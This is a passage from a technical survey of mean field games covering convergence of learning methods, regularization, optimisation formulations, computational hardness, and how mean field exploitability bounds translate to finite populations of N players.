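With b = 2, the average crowd ends up circling a triangle whose corners have shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, in rotating order. Exploitability is 0.286 at the corners and rises to 0.321 halfway along each side. Total learning time doubles along each side, so each lap takes eight times as long as the one before. Lloyd Shapley described a cycle of this kind in 1964 for a two-player game. Learning in discrete rounds gives nearly the same path, because the steps keep shrinking.

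| Cost of a loss, b | Monotonicity | Exploitability in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Strong, α = 0.25 | 0 after a finite time |
| 1 | Plain | Falls as 1/t |
| 1.1 | None | About 0.033 |
| 2 | None | Between 0.286 and 0.321 |

When b is just above 1, monotonicity is only slightly violated and long-run exploitability is small, close to (b − 1)/3. For larger b, starting near the equilibrium doesn't keep exploitability low. With b = 2 and shares of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, exploitability is only 0.013 at first, but V rises from −0.32 towards 0, so the crowd moves out to the triangle. By round 1,000 the average barely changes from one round to the next, but exploitability is still about 0.3.

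Mirror descent does no better. The distance H from the equilibrium falls in strictly monotone games, but here it grows at a rate of (b − 1)/2 times the sum of the squared deviations from equal shares. The crowd spirals outwards and spends increasingly long periods almost entirely on one action, where exploitability is close to 1.

### Contraction conditions and their limits

Much of the early theory relied on contraction instead of monotonicity. Consider the map that takes a crowd to the crowd produced by a best response to it. If this map multiplies the distance between any two crowds by at most a constant c < 1, there is exactly one equilibrium, and repeating the map converges to it geometrically. A small step then guarantees that the crowd is close to the equilibrium, because the distance between them is at most the size of the latest step divided by 1 − c.

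Cui and Koeppl proved that this condition almost never holds exactly in games with finitely many states, actions and steps. A rule that selects a best response usually chooses from finitely many policies, such as the deterministic ones. Crowds vary continuously, and a continuous map that takes only finitely many values must be constant. So unless the map is constant, it is discontinuous and therefore not a contraction. In their simplest example, players choose left or right, and the penalty for each side is the share of the population that chooses it. This game is strongly monotone, yet repeated best responses make everyone alternate between left and right.

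Entropy regularization turns the best response into a softmax, which removes the jumps. Cui and Koeppl prove that the map is then a contraction if the temperature τ is high enough. For the left-right game the theorem requires τ above 1, although the iteration also converged at somewhat lower temperatures in their experiments. They also prove that the regularized equilibria approach ordinary ones as τ goes to zero. Depending on the game, a temperature high enough to guarantee convergence may be too high for the regularized equilibrium to be close to an ordinary one.

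In the crowd-seeking game, the softmax changes the share at place 1 by at most 1/(2τ) times the change in p, so the map is a contraction for τ > 1/2 and the even split is the only regularized equilibrium. At τ = 0.4 there are three, and in one of them 85.5% of the population is at place 1, with an ordinary exploitability of 0.10. Raising the temperature makes the equilibrium unique by removing the two in which players gather and earn twice as much. Regularization works better in rock-paper-scissors. With b = 2, the bonus for randomness doesn't move the equilibrium, and the iteration converges from nearby crowds if τ is above √7/3, or about 0.88.

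In Cui and Koeppl's experiments, fictitious play reached the equilibrium of the left-right game but not of their version of rock-paper-scissors or of SIS, an epidemic model. In SIS, the best exploitability with a regularizer that pulled towards random play was about 0.281. When they repeatedly replaced random play in the regularizer with the latest policy, much as the proximal-point method does, exploitability fell to about 0.068. The approach failed in a larger taxi game, where the policy switched back and forth between two modes. Random play was so poor in that game, with an exploitability of about 35, that no temperature gave both convergence and good play.

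Researchers still use contraction for regularized games. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) applies it to games that never end, where players care about their long-run average reward. Under the paper's conditions, the regularized game has one equilibrium crowd, and the distance to it shrinks by a constant factor each round. All equilibrium policies agree in every state that this crowd visits.

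### Equilibrium as an optimisation problem

A different approach is to search for a point where the equilibrium conditions hold, without simulating any learning process. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *MF-OMO*, turn these conditions into a single function to minimise. The search has three groups of unknowns. L gives the share of the population in each state taking each action at each step. The numbers y estimate the best reward obtainable from each state, and the numbers z, which can't be negative, estimate how far each action falls short of the best one. The objective adds up three penalties:

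- the squared errors in the population's movement, which vanish if players could actually produce L;
- the squared errors in the equations that link y and z to the rewards;
- the sum of z · L, which vanishes if nobody takes an inferior action.

The objective is zero exactly when L is an equilibrium, and the proof does not assume monotonicity or a unique equilibrium. Each term of the objective involves at most two neighbouring steps of the game, whereas each evaluation of exploitability requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole game.

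In the crowd-seeking game, where only one step matters, the objective is

(y − p − z₁)² + (y − (1 − p) − z₀)² + p · z₁ + (1 − p) · z₀.

Setting y to the best reward p, z₁ to 0 and z₀ to the true shortfall 2p − 1 makes both squares zero, so the objective equals (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is φ. The objective's minimum is therefore at most the exploitability, and Guo, Hu and Zhang prove this for all their games. But the minimum can be much smaller. At p = 0.51, where exploitability is 0.0098, choosing y = 0.5 and z₁ = z₀ = 0 brings the objective down to 0.0002. At p = 0.99, exploitability is the same, but the objective can't go below about 0.0098.

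The bound in the other direction therefore involves the square root of the objective. If rewards and movement change gradually with the crowd and the objective is at most ε², any policy read off from L has an exploitability of at most Cε + ε². The constant C is about 12 million for a game with 100 places, three actions, 15 steps, rewards between −1 and 1 that change by at most the distance between two crowds, and movement that doesn't depend on the crowd. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.01 would then require an objective below 7 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the crowd affects movement, C also grows exponentially with the length of the game. In practice it is better to compute the exploitability of the policy that the search returns directly.

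Guo, Hu and Zhang prove that gradient descent on the objective converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and the game's rewards and movement probabilities are smooth. If that equilibrium is isolated, gradient descent converges to it, so different starting points can recover every isolated equilibrium. One of these is the even split in the crowd-seeking game, which fictitious play moves away from. But from a distant start, gradient descent may stop at a point where the objective is still positive.

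For games with linear rewards and movement that doesn't depend on the crowd, they also give a method that always finishes. At an equilibrium, each combination of state, action and step has either z = 0 or L = 0. Choosing which one is zero for each combination leaves a linear program, so one can try every case. Rock-paper-scissors has eight cases, and the one in which people use all three actions gives equal shares for any b, including values for which fictitious play cycles forever. But a game with 100 states, three actions and 15 steps would have 2^4500 cases. Guo, Hu and Zhang suggest pivoting methods, which move from one case to a neighbouring one instead of trying them all.

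PSRO, which grows a set of strategies, also has a mean field version that doesn't need monotonicity. In *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2022) point out that a payoff table no longer describes the game restricted to the current set of policies, because rewards need not be linear in the crowd's distribution. They instead use a general-purpose search to find the mixture that minimises exploitability within that set. If rewards are continuous in the distribution, some mixture brings this restricted exploitability to zero. Each round then adds a best response from the full game, and the process ends at an equilibrium because there are finitely many deterministic policies. The proof assumes that the search finds the best mixture in every round, although the problem may not be convex.

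Starting from rock, this method solves rock-paper-scissors after adding paper and scissors, whatever the value of b. In the crowd-seeking game it stops at once. If the first policy is to go to place 0, the best response is also to go there, so the method never tries place 1.

### Choosing among equilibria

The starting point thus often decides which equilibrium a method finds. A few results instead give a rule for selecting one. Bayraktar and colleagues add a small penalty for the KL divergence from a chosen reference crowd and let the penalty shrink to zero. In monotone one-shot games, the limit is the equilibrium closest to the reference in KL divergence, provided that exactly one equilibrium is closest and its divergence is finite. They also cite a rule by Cecchin and Delarue for potential games with finitely many states, which adds random shocks that affect all players at once and then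 shrinks the shocks to zero.

A vanishing KL penalty doesn't select a single equilibrium in the crowd-seeking game. With an even split as the reference, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. For every temperature below 1/2, the penalised game has three equilibria, which tend to the three original ones as the temperature falls to zero.

### How hard the general problem is

No method can be fast on every game unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves this for games whose rewards and movement probabilities change gradually with the crowd. The algorithm is given the full game, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to learn the rules.

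In their first setting, play continues forever and the population keeps a constant distribution. Even for a fixed policy, finding a distribution that approximately reproduces itself is PPAD-complete when the crowd affects how players move. The proof encodes a circuit as a game with one state for each component, and the share of the population in that state represents the component's value. Computing a policy's exploitability in such a game requires its stationary distribution, so exploitability can itself be hard to compute. This problem doesn't arise in a game with a fixed number of steps, because one forward pass from the starting distribution gives the population's distribution at every step.

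Finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in games with only two steps. Yardim and colleagues show this for games in which movement doesn't depend on the crowd and rewards are built from the shares by arithmetic, maximum and minimum. For some fixed ε, finding a policy with exploitability of at most ε divided by the number of states is PPAD-complete in these games. Perrin and colleagues' convergence theorem for fictitious play also covers games with crowd-independent movement, but it assumes monotonicity. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, an efficient method needs that assumption or another, such as a concave potential.

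Linear rewards don't remove the difficulty. Yardim and colleagues show this by turning any two-player game into a two-step mean field game. Half of the population starts as player 1 and half as player 2. In the first step, each person picks an action by moving to the state that represents it. In the second, each collects the expected payoff of that action against the other half. If the rewards use the original payoffs, a policy's exploitability equals the average of the two players' gains from deviating, so a fast solver for these mean field games would also solve every two-player game quickly. In this version ε is part of the input, so the proof does not rule out an algorithm that is fast when ε is fairly large and slows down as the required accuracy increases.

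## Finite populations: what a mean field strategy's exploitability says about N players

The results on mean field games so far assume infinitely many players, but people usually compute a mean field policy to use it in a finite population, such as 100 drivers or 10,000 traders. How much one of these players could gain by deviating depends on the policy's mean field exploitability φ and on how closely the infinite population approximates the finite one.

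### Splitting a player's gain

Suppose that N players all follow the policy π. Let J_N(π′, π) be the expected reward of one player who uses π′ while the other N − 1 use π. As before, μ^π is the distribution of an infinite crowd that follows π. The player's gain from switching to π′ splits into three parts:

J_N(π′, π) − J_N(π, π) = [J(π′, μ^π) − J(π, μ^π)] + [J_N(π′, π) − J(π′, μ^π)] + [J(π, μ^π) − J_N(π, π)].

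The first bracket is the gain from deviating in an infinite population, which is at most φ(π). The other two are population errors, one for the player who deviates and one for the player who doesn't. If neither error ever exceeds e_N, the most a player can gain in the finite game lies between φ(π) − 2e_N and φ(π) + 2e_N. More computing can lower φ but not e_N, so reducing φ far below e_N has little benefit.

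The errors have two causes. First, each player has a weight of 1/N in the population, which made defecting slightly less profitable in the finite version of the prisoner's dilemma. Second, N players who randomise independently rarely divide exactly as their probabilities predict.

### Why the error usually shrinks like 1/√N

Suppose that place 0 always gives a reward of 0. Place 1 also gives 0 if it holds at most half of the players. Above half, its reward is minus the excess share, so it is −0.1 when 60% of the players are there. If everyone picks each place with probability 1/2, an infinite population splits evenly, every player gets 0, and φ is 0. In a finite population, more than half of the players sometimes pick place 1, and those players get a negative reward.

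| Players | Standard deviation of the share at place 1 | Average reward at place 1 | Gain from always choosing place 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.0224 | 0.0112 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | −0.0020 | 0.0010 |

The standard deviation is 1/(2√N), so with a hundred times as many players, the fluctuations are ten times smaller. The gain falls slightly more than tenfold because the effect of the player's own weight shrinks a hundredfold.

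The same reasoning works for any one-shot game with S places whose rewards are Lipschitz in the crowd's distribution, with constant L. The average total variation distance between N independent players and their expected distribution is at most ½√((S − 1)/N). The mean field rewards therefore differ from the N-player rewards by at most L times this on average, plus a term of order 1/N for the deviating player's own weight. More places make the approximation worse. When 100 players choose among 100 equally likely places, about 37 places stay empty and the distance averages about 0.37. With 10,000 players and the same 100 places, it averages about 0.04.

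The rate 1/√N is an upper bound, and some errors shrink faster. If the payoff at place 1 is 1/2 minus its share of the players, the effects of overcrowding and undercrowding cancel on average. The gain is 1/(4N), or 0.0025 with 100 players and 0.000025 with 10,000.

Without the Lipschitz condition, the error may not shrink as N grows. Suppose place 0 always pays 0, while place 1 pays −1 when it holds more than half of the players and 0 otherwise. Choosing each place with probability 1/2 is still an equilibrium of the mean field game. But if N is even and everyone plays this way, a player who goes to place 1 finds more than half of the players there with probability exactly 1/2. A player who switches to always choosing place 0 therefore gains 0.25 for every even N.

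The logarithm in the beach bar game can make mean field exploitability overstate what a player gains by deviating in a finite crowd. A policy that leaves a place empty has infinite mean field exploitability, but among N players, one who goes there is 1/N of the crowd and gets a crowd reward of log N, which is only 9.2 for 10,000 players.

Known bounds for continuous spaces can be much weaker. Yardim and colleagues cite a bound by Carmona and Delarue that shrinks as N^(−1/(d+4)) in d dimensions. In two dimensions, making that bound ten times smaller requires a million times as many players.

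### Longer games

If the crowd doesn't affect how players move, their paths are independent and the fluctuations don't build up from step to step, so the population error over H steps is at most about H times the one-shot error. With 100 places, 15 steps, L = 1 and 10,000 players, e_N is at most about 0.75, so a player can gain at most about 1.5 more than φ.

This bound drops to about 0.15 if each player's reward depends only on the share of players at the same place, because the standard deviation of a single share is at most 0.005. Yardim and He (2024) note in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such local dependence is common in games with a spatial layout.

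If the crowd does affect movement, an early imbalance changes where players go next. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two crowds that follow the same policy. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most K and adds new sampling noise of order 1/√N. Yardim and colleagues prove that when all players use a mean field equilibrium policy, each can gain at most an amount of order

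H² · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1)) / √N.

For K below 1 this grows like H², and for K = 1 like H³. For K above 1 it grows exponentially with the length of the game.

They also construct a game in which the exponential dependence occurs. It has six states and two actions, and the players start on the left or the right with equal probability. Every second step they choose a side again, and the probability of going left rises steeply with the share of players already there. With infinitely many players, the split stays exactly even, and the unique equilibrium policy is to choose actions at random. With finitely many, the initial split is slightly uneven, and the imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps.

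With 10,000 players, the imbalance starts at around 0.01, so after about six steps nearly everyone is on the same side. A hundred times as many players would delay this by only about three steps. From then on, under these rewards, a player who still chooses at random loses a roughly constant amount per step compared with the best response. The gain from deviating therefore grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps and about 10^15 for 50.

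The policy's mean field exploitability is exactly zero, so the problem cannot be detected from φ. Yardim and colleagues point to another policy, the same at every step, that does well in the finite game, with exploitability per step at most of order log N / H.

Games that never end, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, have the same weakness. If the crowd's movement never enlarges differences between crowds, a player's gain from deviating shrinks as 1/√N. Otherwise it may shrink no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)). For γ = 0.9, cutting the gain tenfold could then take nearly four million times as many players, instead of 100 times as many.

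The usual rate can still hold when randomness affects the whole crowd at once. In *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games*, one influential player makes the crowd's path random even in the limit, so the proof compares probability distributions of crowds instead of a single path. For a fixed number of steps, the gain from deviating is still of order 1/√N if rewards, movement and policies all change gradually with the crowd. The computed policies jump at certain crowd distributions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, although they stayed close to the mean field prediction in the experiments.

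### From N players to the crowd and back

All of these bounds start from a mean field equilibrium. Cheng and Jaimungal (2023), in *Risk-averse mean field games*, instead compare exploitabilities directly, for any policy and without assuming a unique equilibrium. Their bounds hold for each fixed N.

One theorem shows that if all N players use the same mean field policy, each player's exploitability differs from the policy's mean field exploitability φ by at most an error that doesn't depend on the policy. In the crowd-seeking game with two places, for example, the same bound applies to all three equilibria. It also applies to policies far from equilibrium, where each player can gain about φ by deviating.

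The other theorem goes from the N-player game to the mean field game, and lets every player use a different policy. Cheng and Jaimungal construct an average policy that takes each action in proportion to how many players would take it in that state. When players care about expected reward, this policy's mean field exploitability is within a small error of the players' average exploitability. The average policy of any approximate equilibrium of a large finite game is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the mean field game.

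An exact N-player equilibrium can become exploitable when the players switch to its mean field counterpart. In the game where place 1 gives a lower payoff when it is over half full, suppose that 50 of 100 players always choose place 0 and the other 50 always choose place 1. This is an exact equilibrium. Its mean field counterpart is to choose each place with probability 1/2. If all 100 players adopt that policy, each can gain 0.0112 by deviating, because the players no longer coordinate their choices.

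The theorems require each player's policy to change gradually with the distribution of the population. To see why, suppose players in the crowd-seeking game choose twice, first at random and then by going to whichever place was fuller. Everyone ends up at place 0 in about half of the games and at place 1 in the rest. A mean field path is deterministic, so it cannot describe both outcomes, even for very large N.

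The bounds also cover players who dislike risk. But if players prefer fixed actions to random ones, the averaging step can miss equilibria of the finite game. The error terms tend to zero as N grows, but Cheng and Jaimungal say their convergence rate could be improved significantly.

### Players who are not identical

Real players differ in their rewards and in how they move. Yardim and He use two numbers, α and β, to measure how far a game is from perfect symmetry. They first model each player's rewards and movement probabilities as depending only on the distribution of the other players, and then average these over players. α is the largest difference between any player's true movement probabilities and the averaged ones, and β is the largest difference in rewards.

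If all players use a mean field equilibrium policy of the average model, no player can gain more than an amount of order

H² · (1 + K + … + K^(H−1)) · (1/√N + α) + βH.

The last term bounds the effect of reward errors. If rewards are wrong by at most β per step, each total over H steps is wrong by at most βH. The gain is the difference between two totals, so it is wrong by at most 2βH, which is 0.3 for 15 steps and β = 0.01. Errors in movement are more serious, because they change the crowd and can build up just as sampling noise does.

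Every game has some α and β, but the bound is useless if they are large, so the approximation only works in games without dominant players. Suppose, for example, that everyone's reward is 1 if one particular player chooses a certain action and 0 otherwise. The average model replaces this reward with the share of players who choose the action, so β is close to 1.

Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, divide the players into groups and treat each group as its own population in a mean field game. They prove that the players' average exploitability is at most the mean field exploitability plus a population error, which falls as groups get larger, and a heterogeneity error, which measures how far players differ from their group's model.

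Larger groups reduce the population error but increase the heterogeneity error. As a simplified illustration, suppose that 10,000 players differ in a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let the population error be 1/√n for groups of n players, and let the heterogeneity error be the players' average distance from the middle of their group.

| Groups | Players per group | Population error | Heterogeneity error | Total |
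|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 16 | 625 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

The best number of groups here is about 14. When players differ in known parameters, Cont and Hu formulate the choice of groups as an optimisation problem. For very large populations, the problem resembles K-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around their centres.

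### Average and worst-case guarantees

Yardim and He's bound applies to every player, while Cont and Hu's applies only to the average. A small average can include a large gain for one player, especially in a large population. With 10,000 players and an average exploitability of 0.01, a single player might be able to gain 100. The share of players who can gain more than g is at most the average divided by g, which limits how many players have a large gain but not how large it is.

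Identical players who share a policy can also have different gains from deviating once they know where they start. The few who start in a remote place may each be able to gain far more than φ. The backward calculation of a best response already gives its value from every starting place, so computing the largest gain instead of the average takes almost no extra work.

For an exact mean field equilibrium, only the population error remains. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, point out that nearly all earlier results show this error vanishing only on average or in probability, so a few players with unusual starting positions could still gain a lot by deviating.

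They propose a uniform notion, the (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium. In a game with N players, no player who starts within a distance N^δ of the origin can gain more than ε, given their own starting position. Djete and Touzi prove that a mean field equilibrium policy meets this standard for any ε once N is large enough. For a game with one move, their main conditions are:

- The starting positions settle into a fixed distribution as N grows.
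- Rewards and movement change continuously with the crowd, and a player's next position grows at most linearly with the starting one.
- A change in the crowd moves each player by less than the size of the change. The crowd includes the players' final positions, so a stronger effect could feed back on itself.

The permitted δ depends on the measure of distance between crowds. If that measure averages the p-th power of the distance that players must move, δ must be below 1/p. One player at distance R adds about R^p/N to the average, which stays small only if R grows more slowly than N^(1/p). For p = 2 and 10,000 players, N^(1/p) is 100. If the distance is bounded, no single player can change the crowd much, so the guarantee covers everyone.

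Djete and Touzi prove a similar theorem in continuous time, for players who control their speed but not the random disturbances to their movement. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and bounded speeds that change gradually with the crowd. Neither theorem gives a rate, so neither shows how many players are enough for a given ε. When all positions lie in a bounded region, the uniform notion adds nothing to earlier results, because no player can start far out.

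### Estimating exploitability with N players

Computing an exact best response is rarely feasible in the finite game, because a deviating player's expected reward depends on where everyone else is. With 100 players and 100 places, the other 99 can be distributed in about 10^58 ways. Instead, one can simulate the game with all N players following π, then again with one player switched to a promising deviation, such as the best response to the infinite crowd or a policy learned by reinforcement learning. The difference in that player's average reward estimates a lower bound on the exploitability. If e_N is known, φ + 2e_N is an upper bound.

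Small gains from deviating are hard to measure because each run provides only one reward for the deviating player. If that reward has a standard deviation of 1, estimating its average with a standard error of 0.0025 takes 160,000 runs. Using the same random numbers in the simulations with and without the deviation can reduce the noise in the difference. When comparing several deviations, one should choose the best on one set of runs and measure its gain on another, since it may have scored highest by chance.

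The result also depends on what the deviating player can see. Cont and Hu let players react only to their own state, while Cheng and Jaimungal let the deviator observe every player's state. More information can only increase the possible gain, so the two definitions can give different values for the same policy.

Simulations can also show how quickly the population error grows with the length H of the game. Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, trained a planner on recorded games and tested it with more than a thousand players. Their bound on the population error grows as H²/√N, provided that errors build up only by a limited factor over the game. In three benchmarks, the measured error grew as H to a power between 1.86 and 2.11, so doubling the length multiplied the error by 3.6 to 4.3.

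This is far from the exponential growth in Yardim and colleagues' example, but the planner also replans from the players' actual positions at every step, which a policy fixed in advance can't do, and this helps to stop deviations from accumulating. The bound is also on the gap between the average reward and the best possible, so the experiment supports the H² dependence of the population error but doesn't measure what a single player could gain by deviating.
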